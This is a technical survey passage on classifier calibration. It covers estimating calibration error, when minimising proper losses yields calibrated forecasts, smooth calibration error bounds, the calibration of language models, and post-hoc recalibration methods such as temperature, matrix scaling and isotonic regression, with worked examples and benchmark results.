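In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate calibration error without estimating distances between vectors. The calibration error is the amount by which the best remapping would reduce the loss, so they train a remapping on part of the data and measure the reduction on the rest. An imperfect remapping reduces the loss less than the best one, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true error. They extend the method from proper losses to ordinary distances, such as the sum of |qᵢ − rᵢ| over the classes, by using a different proper loss for each forecast. That sum is easier to estimate than the squared distance, because the remapping only has to move each probability in the right direction. For the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the six-forecast example, any remapping that raises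 the first probability, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged gives the exact sum.

To test the method, Berta and colleagues took the forecasts of 168 real classifiers with 3 to 26 classes and drew new outcomes from known frequencies, so they could compute the true errors. Their estimator was the most accurate of the five compared. In the median case it recovered 72% of the summed absolute error but only 30% of the squared error, which is the Brier score's calibration error. The older kernel estimator overestimated the error 99% of the time. Even the best current method can therefore miss most of the Brier calibration error of a model with a few dozen classes or fewer, and a small estimate is weak evidence that the model is fully calibrated.

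## When minimising a proper loss gives calibrated forecasts

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that minimising a strictly proper loss over all possible forecasters gives calibrated forecasts, because the loss is lowest at the true probabilities, which are calibrated. Training searches a restricted family of models that rarely contains the true probabilities, so this argument does not guarantee that a trained model is calibrated. Many people still expect a model trained on a proper loss to give calibrated forecasts without further correction. For example, according to the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, logistic regression does so by default because it minimises the log loss.

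### Logistic regression can pass over a calibrated forecast

In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, two classes are equally common. The input x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 3 for class 1 and between −3 and 1 for class 2. The probability of class 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 1/2 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

The best logistic regression has a score of about 1.45x. At x = 0.8 it gives class 1 a probability of 0.76 when the true probability is 0.5, and at x = 1.5 it gives 0.90 when the true probability is 1. On average the forecast differs from the frequency of class 1 by 0.12.

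The same family of models contains the constant forecast 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. Training does not select it because its expected log loss is 0.69, higher than the miscalibrated model's 0.42. The true probabilities would give a loss of 0.35, but no logistic regression on x can produce them.

Training can give calibrated forecasts even if the family doesn't contain the truth. Suppose a family contains every model that can be made by remapping the forecasts of a model in it. If a model's forecasts aren't fully calibrated, some remapping lowers its expected loss under a strictly proper loss. The model with the lowest expected loss in the family must therefore be fully calibrated, however far it is from the truth. Decision trees are such a family, because a tree gives the same forecast to all cases that reach the same leaf, and remapping only changes the forecasts at the leaves. The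 argument doesn't usually apply to logistic regression, since remapping its forecasts usually gives a model outside the family.

### Averages that a canonical loss gets right

Even a restricted linear model gets some averages right if it minimises a canonical loss. Let the score for class i be vᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, with an intercept bᵢ for every class except the reference class. The gradient of a canonical loss in the scores is the forecast minus the outcome. Raising bᵢ raises vᵢ by the same amount in every case, so the slope of the average training loss in bᵢ is the average of qᵢ − yᵢ. This slope is zero at the minimum, which gives

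average forecast for class i = share of the training cases in class i.

The average forecast also equals the observed frequency for the reference class, because both sum to 1 over the classes. If 40 of 100 training days were sunny, 35 cloudy and 25 rainy, the average forecast is exactly (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), even if linear scores are a poor model of the weather.

The slope of the average loss with respect to the weight on a feature xⱼ is the average of (qᵢ − yᵢ)xⱼ, which is also zero at the minimum. Suppose xⱼ is 1 on winter days and 0 on other days. Only winter days contribute to the average, so the average winter forecast equals the class frequencies in winter. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that this "balance property" holds for every category that has its own 0/1 feature.

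A numerical feature gives a weaker guarantee. If income enters the model as a number, the forecast errors average to zero when weighted by income. The forecasts could still be 0.05 too high for people with low and high incomes and 0.10 too low for those in the middle.

The balance property matters to insurers, who want predicted claims to add up to the actual total. *The Balance Property* (2026) proves that it holds for generalised linear models that use their canonical link and are fitted by maximum likelihood, and adds that it generally fails for other links.

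With a link other than the canonical one, the fitting equations weight the errors. *Covariate adjustment in randomised trials* (2021) shows that each term is multiplied by the rate at which the canonical score changes with the model's own score. For example, if a model uses the log loss but takes its linear score directly as the probability q, this factor is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at q = 0.5 and about 8 at q = 0.146.

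Suppose two equally large groups have these forecasts and only the intercept remains to fit. The second group has twice the weight of the first. If the forecasts are 0.10 too high in the first group and 0.05 too low in the second, the weighted errors cancel, since 1 × 0.10 = 2 × 0.05. Training stops there, even though the average forecast is 0.025 too high.

Medical statisticians use this property of canonical links in randomised trials. To estimate the average outcome if everyone received a treatment, they can fit a model, forecast each participant's outcome under the treatment, and average the forecasts. A more cautious estimate adds the average error among participants who received the treatment. *Covariate adjustment and prediction of mean response in randomised trials* (2017) points out that this correction is exactly zero when the model has a canonical link, an intercept and a treatment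 indicator. The simple average therefore approaches the right answer as the trial grows, even if the outcome model is wrong.

The equalities depend on minimising the loss completely, with no penalty on the weights. If training adds c/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, the average of (yᵢ − qᵢ)xⱼ equals c times the weight instead of zero. With c = 0.01, forecasts for a group that contains a tenth of the cases and has a weight of 2 are 0.2 too low on average. The equalities also hold only on the training data. In one example in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a model's average error, in the units of the outcome, was 0 on the training data and 109 on the test data, though a t-test did not find the test error significantly different from 0.

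A deep network that ends in a linear layer with intercepts satisfies the same equalities if training minimises the loss over that layer. The features are then the outputs of the layer below.

### Why correct averages fall short of calibration

The logistic regression in the example satisfies these equalities. Its average forecast is 0.5, the frequency of class 1, and its errors weighted by x average to zero. Its forecasts are too extreme when x is between −1 and 1 and not extreme enough outside that range, and the two kinds of error cancel in the weighted average.

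The equalities apply to groups defined by the input, whereas calibration concerns groups defined by the forecast. Adding a 0/1 feature for each group of inputs doesn't produce calibration, because the groups that matter for calibration depend on the forecasts, which aren't known until the model has been fitted.

Research on algorithmic fairness uses the same distinction. A forecaster is multiaccurate for a set of functions w if the average of (y − q)w(x) is close to zero for every w in the set. A linear model fitted with its canonical loss is therefore multiaccurate on its training data for its own features. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets w depend on the forecast as well as the input, so it requires calibration within each group.

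### Smooth calibration error and the post-processing gap

No practical model family contains every possible remapping of its own forecasts. Błasiok and colleagues therefore ask what follows if simple corrections can't lower the loss by much. They work with two classes, where q is the forecast for class 1 and y is 1 if class 1 occurs and 0 otherwise.

Their measure is the smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proposed in 2008:

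smCE = the largest average of (y − q)η(q) over all functions η.

Here η and its slope both lie between −1 and 1. Without the limit on the slope, the largest average would be the average distance between the forecast q and r, the frequency of class 1 among cases with that forecast.

The limit on the slope of η prevents tiny changes in the forecasts from causing large changes in the smooth calibration error. Suppose a model forecasts 0.49 for half of all cases, in which class 1 never occurs, and 0.51 for the other half, in which it always does. The average distance between q and r is 0.49, although changing every forecast to 0.50 would make the model perfectly calibrated. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0049, because η can differ by at most 0.02 between the two forecasts.

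The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected loss from replacing q with q + η(q), where the slope of η is again at most 1 and the new forecast stays between 0 and 1. For the squared loss (y − q)², Błasiok and colleagues proved that

smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 smCE.

Both halves of the proof expand the square. The correction lowers the expected loss by

2 × average of (y − q)η(q) − average of η(q)².

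The first term is at most 2 smCE and the second only reduces the gain, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let η be any allowed function and let β be the average of (y − q)η(q). With βη as the correction, the gain is at least 2β² − β² = β², because η² is at most 1. If the corrected forecast falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end lowers the loss further. Choosing the η with the largest β gives the lower bound smCE².

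The constants can't be improved. In the example with forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, the gap is 0.0097, almost exactly twice the smooth calibration error. At the other extreme, if a model always forecasts 0.6 and the true probability is always 0.5, the smooth calibration error is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, its square.

Where a model falls between the bounds depends on how its errors are distributed. If every forecast is 0.005 too high, the smooth calibration error is 0.005 and the gap is 0.000025. If 1% of the forecasts are 0.5 too high and the rest are right, the smooth calibration error is the same but the gap is 0.0025, a hundred times larger. A small gap guarantees a small calibration error, but the guarantee is loose, since a gap of 0.0001 still allows a smooth calibration error of 0.01.

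### Correcting scores instead of probabilities

The same result fails for the log loss if the corrections apply to the probabilities. Suppose two inputs are equally common, with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and a model forecasts ε and 1 − ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the smooth calibration error approaches only 0.05, but the log loss grows without limit. A simple correction that moves the forecasts to 0.1 and 0.9 keeps the loss finite, so the gap between the original and corrected losses also grows without limit.

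Błasiok and colleagues solve this problem by applying the corrections to the scores under the canonical link. A correction w changes the score from v to v + βw, and the loss falls at rate (y − q)w as β rises from zero. A smooth calibration error measures the average of this product, so calibration error in these coordinates is the slope of the loss in the direction of a correction. This also suits neural networks, because an extra layer would go before the softmax.

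The size of the gain depends on how quickly the slope weakens as the score moves. Let λ be the largest second derivative of G*, which is the fastest rate at which the forecast can change with the score. For the two-class log loss, λ is 1/4. Błasiok and colleagues allow corrections of up to 1/λ, or 4 units of log-odds, with a slope of at most 1 in the score. The smooth calibration error then uses functions of the score with a slope of at most 1/4, and the bounds become

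2 smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 4 smCE.

This version of the smooth calibration error is never smaller than the original, so a small gap under the log loss implies that both errors are small.

### The bound for several classes

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the theorem to K classes. Let y be the vector that marks the class that occurred, and let w be a function that takes the input and the scores and returns a vector of length at most 1. Choose a family of such functions. The calibration error for that family, written CE, is the largest absolute value of the average of (y − q)·w over the family. The gap is the largest reduction in expected canonical loss from changing the scores v to v + βw, with β between −1/λ and 1/λ. The theorem states that

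CE²/2 ≤ λ × gap ≤ CE.

To prove the theorem, let Δ be the average of (y − q)·w. The canonical loss is G*(v) − v·y, so the correction lowers the average loss by βΔ minus the average gap between G* and its tangent plane at v. That gap is never negative, so the gain is at most βΔ, which is at most |Δ|/λ. The gap is also at most λβ²/2, so choosing β = Δ/λ gives a gain of at least Δ²/(2λ). This choice of β requires |Δ| ≤ 1. The theorem omits that condition, but it fails only for extremely bad forecasts.

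The family of functions determines which kind of calibration the theorem covers:

- Functions of the input alone give multiaccuracy.
- Functions of the highest probability that adjust only the top class give top-class calibration.
- All functions of the forecast vector give full calibration, and CE is then the average distance between q and r.

The six forecasts obtained by permuting (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are perfectly calibrated class-wise but not fully calibrated. Their class-wise calibration is perfect, so by the upper bound no correction that adjusts each class's score using only that class's probability can lower the log loss. Their full calibration error (CE) is 0.141, and a correction that uses the whole forecast vector lowers the log loss by about 0.035. With λ = 1/2, the three quantities in the theorem are 0.010, 0.018 and 0.141.

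Nakkiran and colleagues use λ = 1/4 for the log loss with any number of classes, but that value is right only for two classes and a single score. With one score per class, λ is 1/2. For example, if a model always forecasts (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.4, 0), then CE²/2 is 0.010 and the gap is 0.0201. The lower bound requires CE²/2 to be at most λ times the gap, which is 0.005 with λ = 1/4 and just above 0.010 with λ = 1/2. They also remark that both bounds become quadratic in CE if G* is strongly convex. The example in which 1% of forecasts are off by 0.5 is a counterexample, because the squared loss is strongly convex in the scores but the gap there is far larger than CE².

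The lower bound requires G* to be smooth. Since the second derivatives of G* are the inverse of those of G, λ is large when G has very little curvature somewhere. The experiment by Turtel and colleagues uses the Beta(8,8) loss, whose weight falls to zero at thresholds of 0 and 1. This makes λ infinite, so a small gap is weak evidence of calibration.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) reports that the number of cases needed to measure calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes even if the functions have limited slopes, so researchers restrict the family of functions instead.

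### Training that leaves no easy gains

The theorem implies that a simple correction would lower the loss of any model with a large smooth calibration error. Błasiok and colleagues use this to prove that some procedures give calibrated models. Suppose training minimises the expected squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, where λ is now a penalty chosen by the user. Suppose also that correcting a model's forecasts gives another model in the family and adds at most 1 to the complexity. A correction can't reduce the best model's expected squared loss by more than λ, because the corrected model would then have a lower penalised loss. The best model's smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ, or 0.05 for λ = 0.0025.

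In another procedure, the user trains models of increasing size and stops when the next size would lower the squared loss by less than α. If each larger size can represent the previous model plus a correction to its forecasts, the final model has a smooth calibration error of at most √α. The procedure takes at most 1/α steps, but it assumes that training finds the best model of each size.

A neural network can represent a simple correction to its forecasts by adding a few layers, so Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers of leading networks have already achieved the reduction in loss that such corrections offer. They present this argument as a heuristic, because nobody has proved that ordinary training of a deep network reaches a small post-processing gap. The argument doesn't apply to a logistic regression, which can't represent the correction that its forecasts need.

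### Language models and the meaning of their answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this idea on language models. A model can answer "What is the capital of France?" in many ways, including "Paris" and "It's Paris", so they drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the model's confidence to be the share of answers in the largest group, and counted the model as right if that group matched the correct answer. They were therefore measuring top-class calibration, with meanings as the classes.

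The log loss on whole texts connects this kind of calibration to the theorem. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when its expected log loss cannot be lowered by multiplying the probabilities of all texts with its most likely meaning by a factor that depends only on its confidence, then rescaling. If a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, multiplying those probabilities by 0.64 and rescaling would lower its expected loss.

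A language model would have to make this change one token at a time. Suppose that starting with "Paris" always leads to the top meaning and starting with "The" does so 70% of the time. The model would multiply the probability of "Paris" by 0.64 and that of "The" by 0.75, then rescale. To do this, it must estimate what its answer will mean before writing it. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training on the log loss removes any gain that a model can learn easily, so they expect calibration only when the model can easily make this estimate.

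The researchers ran over 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of mathematics problems, GSM8K at school level and OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly at competition level, and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Base models have only learned to predict text, while instruction-tuned models have also been trained to follow requests. The models answered in a few words, in one sentence or, for mathematics, after writing out their reasoning (chain of thought).

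| Model | Short or one-sentence answers | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Many miscalibrated, mostly overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. With chain of thought, models were underconfident because the most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

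Further training doesn't always harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with the log loss were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimisation. That method teaches a model to favour the answers that people prefer and is not based on a proper loss. Turtel and colleagues reduced a forecasting model's calibration error by using a proper loss as the reward in reinforcement learning.

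Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training small add-ons for five base models on GSM8K. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons did this accurately were also well calibrated, and chain-of-thought answers were the hardest to predict. The results, from 15 combinations of model and answer style, support the explanation but don't prove it, because other properties of chain-of-thought answers could affect both calibration and the add-ons' accuracy.

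The prediction also applies only to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where the training text is often wrong. The results concern confidence measured from repeated samples, so a probability the model states in words could behave differently.

### Overconfident image classifiers

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that modern image classifiers were badly overconfident, although they had been trained on the log loss. Earlier, much smaller networks had been well calibrated, and in 2021 Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that newer image classifiers were well calibrated again. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between training and test loss. The 2017 classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so minimising their training loss was very different from minimising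 their test loss. Newer models learn from so much data that minimising one nearly minimises the other.

For example, suppose a two-class classifier always gives its top class a probability of 0.8, and is right on every training case and on 80% of test cases. It is perfectly calibrated on the test data. Multiplying all its scores by 3.3 raises the top probability to 0.99. The training loss falls from 0.22 to 0.01, so training favours the change, but the test loss rises from 0.50 to about 0.93. Accuracy doesn't change, so a developer who watches only accuracy will not notice the higher test loss.

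Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is why language models behave differently. Language model developers monitor the loss on held-out data and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as the error rate falls. This fits the theorem, which requires a small post-processing gap on new data. But the explanation is after the fact, since neither group tested it by training the same classifier under both stopping rules.

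### From training data to new data

Two papers from 2025 bound how much calibration can worsen between training data and new data, both for two classes. In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) proved a bound that holds for every model in a family at once. The smooth calibration errors on the training data and on the whole population differ by at most the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases, and a term that measures the richness of the family, for example by how well its models can match random labels.

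Calibration error is harder to analyse than an average loss because the worst function η depends on all the cases together. Futami and Nitanda showed that replacing one case changes the result only slightly, and that choosing η does not make the family richer. For a classifier that can fit any set of labels, the richness term is so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee, which is consistent with the image classifiers of 2017.

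The gradient for each training case is the forecast minus the outcome, so the smooth calibration error on the training data measures how strongly the gradients correlate with a smooth function of the forecast. Each step of gradient boosting adds a small model that approximates the negative gradient, and Futami and Nitanda proved that the training calibration error decreases as boosting with trees continues. More steps also make the model family more complex, so the number of steps has to balance this complexity against the training calibration error.

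Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study a common form of training, which minimises the average squared loss plus λ times the squared size of the model. If the family contains every corrected version of its models, and their size is at most 1, then the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most

√(λ + the amount by which training misses the minimum).

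The argument that Błasiok and colleagues used for complexity penalties applies here because a correction can change the penalty by at most λ. On new data, the bound also includes a richness term and a term for chance. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the chance term is about 0.012.

A smaller λ lowers the first term but allows larger models, which raises the richness term. Fujisawa and Futami analyse kernel methods, which forecast from the similarity between a new case and each training case. For these methods, the two terms balance best when λ shrinks as 1/√n. The bound on the calibration error then shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

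The assumption about corrected versions is restrictive. Fujisawa and Futami proved that it holds for the Laplace kernel, a standard measure of similarity, when the model has a single input. It fails for that kernel with several inputs and for the widely used Gaussian kernel, although a weaker guarantee with slower convergence remains. Models that turn another model's raw score into a better probability usually have a single input.

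## Correcting probabilities after training

Recalibration, or post-hoc calibration, can often remove much of a trained model's calibration error without training the model again. The usual method keeps the model fixed and fits a new map from its raw scores to probabilities by minimising the average of a proper loss over labelled cases that the model has not seen. The best map would replace each forecast q with the class frequencies r observed with it, but a finite number of cases is not enough to determine that map, so each method searches a smaller family of maps.

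### Temperature, vector and matrix scaling

The simplest family has one parameter, the temperature T, and divides every raw score by it before applying softmax. The scores (2, 1.2, 0) give the forecast (0.631, 0.284, 0.085) at T = 1. At T = 2 the scores become (1, 0.6, 0) and the forecast becomes (0.491, 0.329, 0.180). A temperature above 1 makes every forecast less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident.

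Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling and two larger families, vector scaling and matrix scaling, in the 2017 paper that reported overconfident image classifiers. Meelis Kull and colleagues added Dirichlet calibration in 2019. All four methods apply softmax as their last step.

| Method | Scores that enter softmax | Parameters | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | v/T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
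| Vector scaling | aᵢvᵢ + bᵢ for each class i | 2K | 20 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | Wv + b | K² + K | 110 | 1,001,000 |
| Dirichlet calibration | W log q + b | K² + K | 110 | 1,001,000 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a case's scores by the same positive number T. This keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. But it can change which of two cases has the higher probability for a given class. At T = 1, the scores (1, 0, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.58 and the scores (2, 2, −10) give it 0.50. At T = 2, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.50, so the second case now ranks higher.

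Vector scaling can reorder the classes. If it adds 1 to the score for cloud, the scores (2, 1.2, 0) become (2, 2.2, 0) and cloud overtakes sun. Matrix scaling can also use one class's score to correct another's. Suppose a model tends to miss rain when it gives cloud a high score. Adding half the score for cloud to the score for rain turns (2, 1.2, 0) into (2, 1.2, 0.6), which raises the forecast for rain from 0.085 to 0.145.

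Dirichlet calibration works like matrix scaling but starts from the logarithms of the model's probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) traces it to the assumption that the forecasts follow a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, a standard family on the simplex. The log-probabilities equal the raw scores minus a number that is the same for every class but differs from case to case. For the scores (2, 1.2, 0), it is 2.46. This number doesn't affect temperature scaling. Vector and matrix scaling can multiply it by a different weight for each class, so their forecasts can depend on whether they start from raw scores or log-probabilities.

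### Fitting the map

With the log loss, all of these fits are convex problems, because the loss is convex in the softmax inputs and those inputs are linear in the parameters. For temperature scaling, this linearity requires using β = 1/T as the parameter instead of T.

The slope of the average loss in β is the average of (q − y)·v, where y is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. At the minimum, the average score predicted by the forecasts therefore equals the average score of the classes that occurred. Suppose every held-out case has the scores 2, 1.2 and 0 in some order. At T = 1 the forecasts predict an average score of 1.60. If the classes that occurred had an average score of only 1.38, the model was overconfident, and setting T = 2 lowers the predicted average to 1.38.

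The loss has a single minimum in T but is not convex, because it levels off at log K as T grows. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, point out that most software still searches over T, and that poor step sizes sometimes lead it to a worse answer. Their program uses bisection to find where the slope in β is zero. It then mixes the uniform forecast into the result with weight 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out cases. Otherwise, a model that was right on every held-out case would make nearly certain forecasts, because its fitted temperature would be close to zero.

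Fitting with the Brier score and softmax is not a convex problem, because softmax is not the inverse canonical link of the Brier score. The earlier single-weight model was in effect temperature scaling with the weight equal to 1/T, and gradient descent on the Brier score moved that weight in the wrong direction. Searching the whole range of temperatures avoids this problem, but a similar search over the parameters of matrix scaling is impractical.

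The choice of loss also matters when no map in the family corrects the forecasts exactly. Suppose a two-class model's forecasts have log-odds of 1 in half of all cases, where its top class is right 60% of the time, and log-odds of 4 in the other half, where its top class is right 95% of the time. The first group needs a temperature of about 2.5 and the second about 1.4. Fitting a single temperature to all cases gives 1.50 with the log loss and 1.67 with the Brier score, because the log loss gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

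### Keeping matrix scaling under control

*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows when the larger families are needed. Suppose a two-class model's score s is normally distributed within each class, with mean 3 in class 1, mean −3 in class 2, and variance 12 in both. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives true log-odds of s/2, so temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 is exact. Unequal class frequencies add a constant to the log-odds, and unequal variances add a term in s². With K classes, matrix scaling is exact if the scores are normal with the same covariance in every class. If the covariances differ, the exact map is quadratic in the scores and has K³ + K² + K parameters.

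A map with so many parameters can overfit the held-out cases. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) compares matrix scaling to adding a layer to the network, which carries the same risk. Berta and colleagues limit the risk by applying temperature scaling first and then penalising every further change. With n held-out cases, they add to the average log loss K/n times the sum of the squared class-specific weights and constants, and K(K − 1)/n times the sum of the squared weights that connect different classes. For 100 classes and 5,000 cases, the two factors are 0.02 and 1.98, so the map stays close to vector scaling unless the data strongly support a connection. With very few cases, it stays close to temperature scaling.

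They judged the methods by the change in loss on test data. This is a fair measure because a remapping can lower the expected loss only by reducing the calibration error, and blurring useful distinctions adds to the same loss. The table gives the average change over 1,365 experiments, which combined seven kinds of model, 65 multiclass tabular datasets and three splits of each dataset.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in log loss |
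|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
| Vector scaling, penalised | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Matrix scaling, structured penalty | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

In a test that treated each dataset as one observation, the structured version of matrix scaling was the only method to beat every other on log loss. Tuning doesn't explain the result, because Berta and colleagues set every penalty strength to 1. They had searched for good strengths on 33 of the datasets and found that 1 did about as well on the other 32. But the comparison may be unfair to Dirichlet calibration, because they fixed its penalty at a default value, whereas its inventors recommend choosing the penalty separately for each dataset. A convergence fault in the original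 program for temperature scaling, which its developers have since fixed, raised the log loss by 0.0278 on average.

Overfitting was a much greater danger on CIFAR-100, where matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters. Across five networks, matrix scaling without a penalty raised the log loss by between 8 and 38. For DenseNet-40 the increase was 29, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the classes that occurred fell by a factor of about four trillion. Dirichlet calibration also raised the log loss on all five networks. Temperature scaling lowered it by 0.13 to 0.96, and the structured version of matrix scaling lowered it by 0.27 to 0.97. Berta and colleagues considered a full matrix too large to fit for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. On one of the two networks tested there, vector scaling raised the log loss by 0.007 without a penalty and lowered it by 0.037 with one,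 while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.035.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed for recalibration in 2002, assumes only that the recalibration map is increasing. With two classes, the increasing map that best fits the held-out cases is the same for every proper loss.

Suppose the model forecast 0.4 in 10 cases, of which 6 were positive, and 0.5 in 20 cases, of which 6 were positive. The frequencies are 0.6 and 0.3, but an increasing map can't send 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.3. Let a and b be the new forecasts, with a no larger than b. If a is smaller than b, then a is below 0.6 or b is above 0.3. Moving that forecast towards its group's frequency never raises a proper loss, so we can repeat this until a and b are equal. For every proper loss, the best common value is the overall frequency, 12/30 = 0.4. The standard algorithm starts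 from single cases and pools neighbours in this way until no pair is out of order.

Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez published a proof of the general result in 2013, and *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) gives a simpler one. Every step relies on two-class forecasts lying on a line. When the constraint rules out the best forecast, the nearest allowed forecast on the same side of it is better than those farther away under every proper loss. Three-class forecasts lie in a triangle, where they can miss the truth in many directions, and which miss is worse depends on the proper loss. The forecast vectors also have no natural order, so "increasing" has no single meaning.

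The common workaround fits one increasing map per class, with that class against all the others, and divides the results by their sum. In the earlier example of separate models for sun, cloud and rain, this would turn 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 into about 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15. The 0.6 for sun was fitted to the held-out cases without accounting for the division, so 0.46 may not match them. Isotonic maps can also give a class probability zero, which makes the log loss infinite if that class occurs.

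### Isotonic maps that sum to 1

Arad and Rosset account for normalisation when fitting the correction. Their first method, NA-FIR, uses one non-decreasing function g for all classes, forecasts g(qᵢ) / Σⱼ g(qⱼ) for class i, and chooses g to minimise the log loss of that forecast. Temperature scaling is the special case g(t) = t^(1/T). Like temperature scaling, NA-FIR never reverses the order of two classes, although it can create ties.

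They describe the fitting problem as non-convex and search for a good solution by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts ones that worsen the fit. The problem is not convex in the values of g, but it is convex in their logarithms, because the objective is then the log loss with softmax. The requirement that g increases remains a simple set of inequalities, so a standard convex solver should find the best solution.

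Their second method, SCIR, sorts each forecast from most to least likely class and adjusts the running totals. For the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the totals are 0.7 for the top class and 0.9 for the top two. For each total, SCIR estimates how often the true class is among the classes included, using a function that increases with both the total and the number of classes. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.85, the new forecast is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), which sums to 1 because each probability is the difference between successive totals, ending at 1.

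Arad and Rosset compared seven methods and the uncorrected forecasts on 75 text and image classifiers. The table gives the average ranks of six of the methods on test log loss, where 1 is the best and 8 the worst. "One-vs-rest" is the workaround with a separate isotonic map for each class.

| Data (number of classes) | Held-out cases per class | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | One-vs-rest | NA-FIR | SCIR |
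|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (5) | 2,500 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 500 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Newsgroup posts (20) | 85 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Reuters news (52) | 12 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 25 to 50 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Food-101 (101) | 62 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
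| ImageNet (1,000) | 12 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

Matrix scaling was the best method when there were five classes with thousands of cases each, but one of the worst when there were many classes. It lowered the accuracy of a DenseNet-121 network on CIFAR-100 from 75.5% to 71.8%. NA-FIR had the best average rank on five of the seven datasets, and temperature scaling was better on Food-101. SCIR often had the lowest top-class calibration error, including for 85% of the CIFAR-100 models, but ranked much worse on log loss, which Arad and Rosset attribute to probabilities close to zero. On ImageNet, SCIR took about two hours to fit, NA-FIR about 15 minutes, and temperature scaling seconds.

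The comparison left out penalised matrix scaling, and the experiments with structured penalties left out NA-FIR and SCIR, so neither study shows which approach is better when K is large. *CalArena* (2026) is a broader benchmark that tests dozens of methods on two-class and multiclass problems from tabular data and images. It too compares methods by proper losses, which reflect any damage to the forecasts' refinement as well as any gain in calibration.

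### Refine, then calibrate

Recalibration also affects when training should stop. Developers usually keep the version of a model with the lowest loss on held-out data, but the two parts of this loss, calibration error and refinement, often reach their lowest points at different times. Temperature scaling can later remove much of the calibration error, but it can't reduce the refinement because it keeps different forecasts distinct. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues therefore propose keeping the version with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, which serves as an estimate of the refinement. The estimate is too high wherever temperature scaling leaves some calibration error.

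They trained two image networks ten times on each of three datasets, for 300 passes through the data each time, and held out 10% of the training cases. The table gives the average test log loss under each stopping rule. They applied temperature scaling to every final model, so the differences come only from the choice of version.

| Network and data | Lowest held-out loss | Lowest held-out loss after temperature scaling |
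|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
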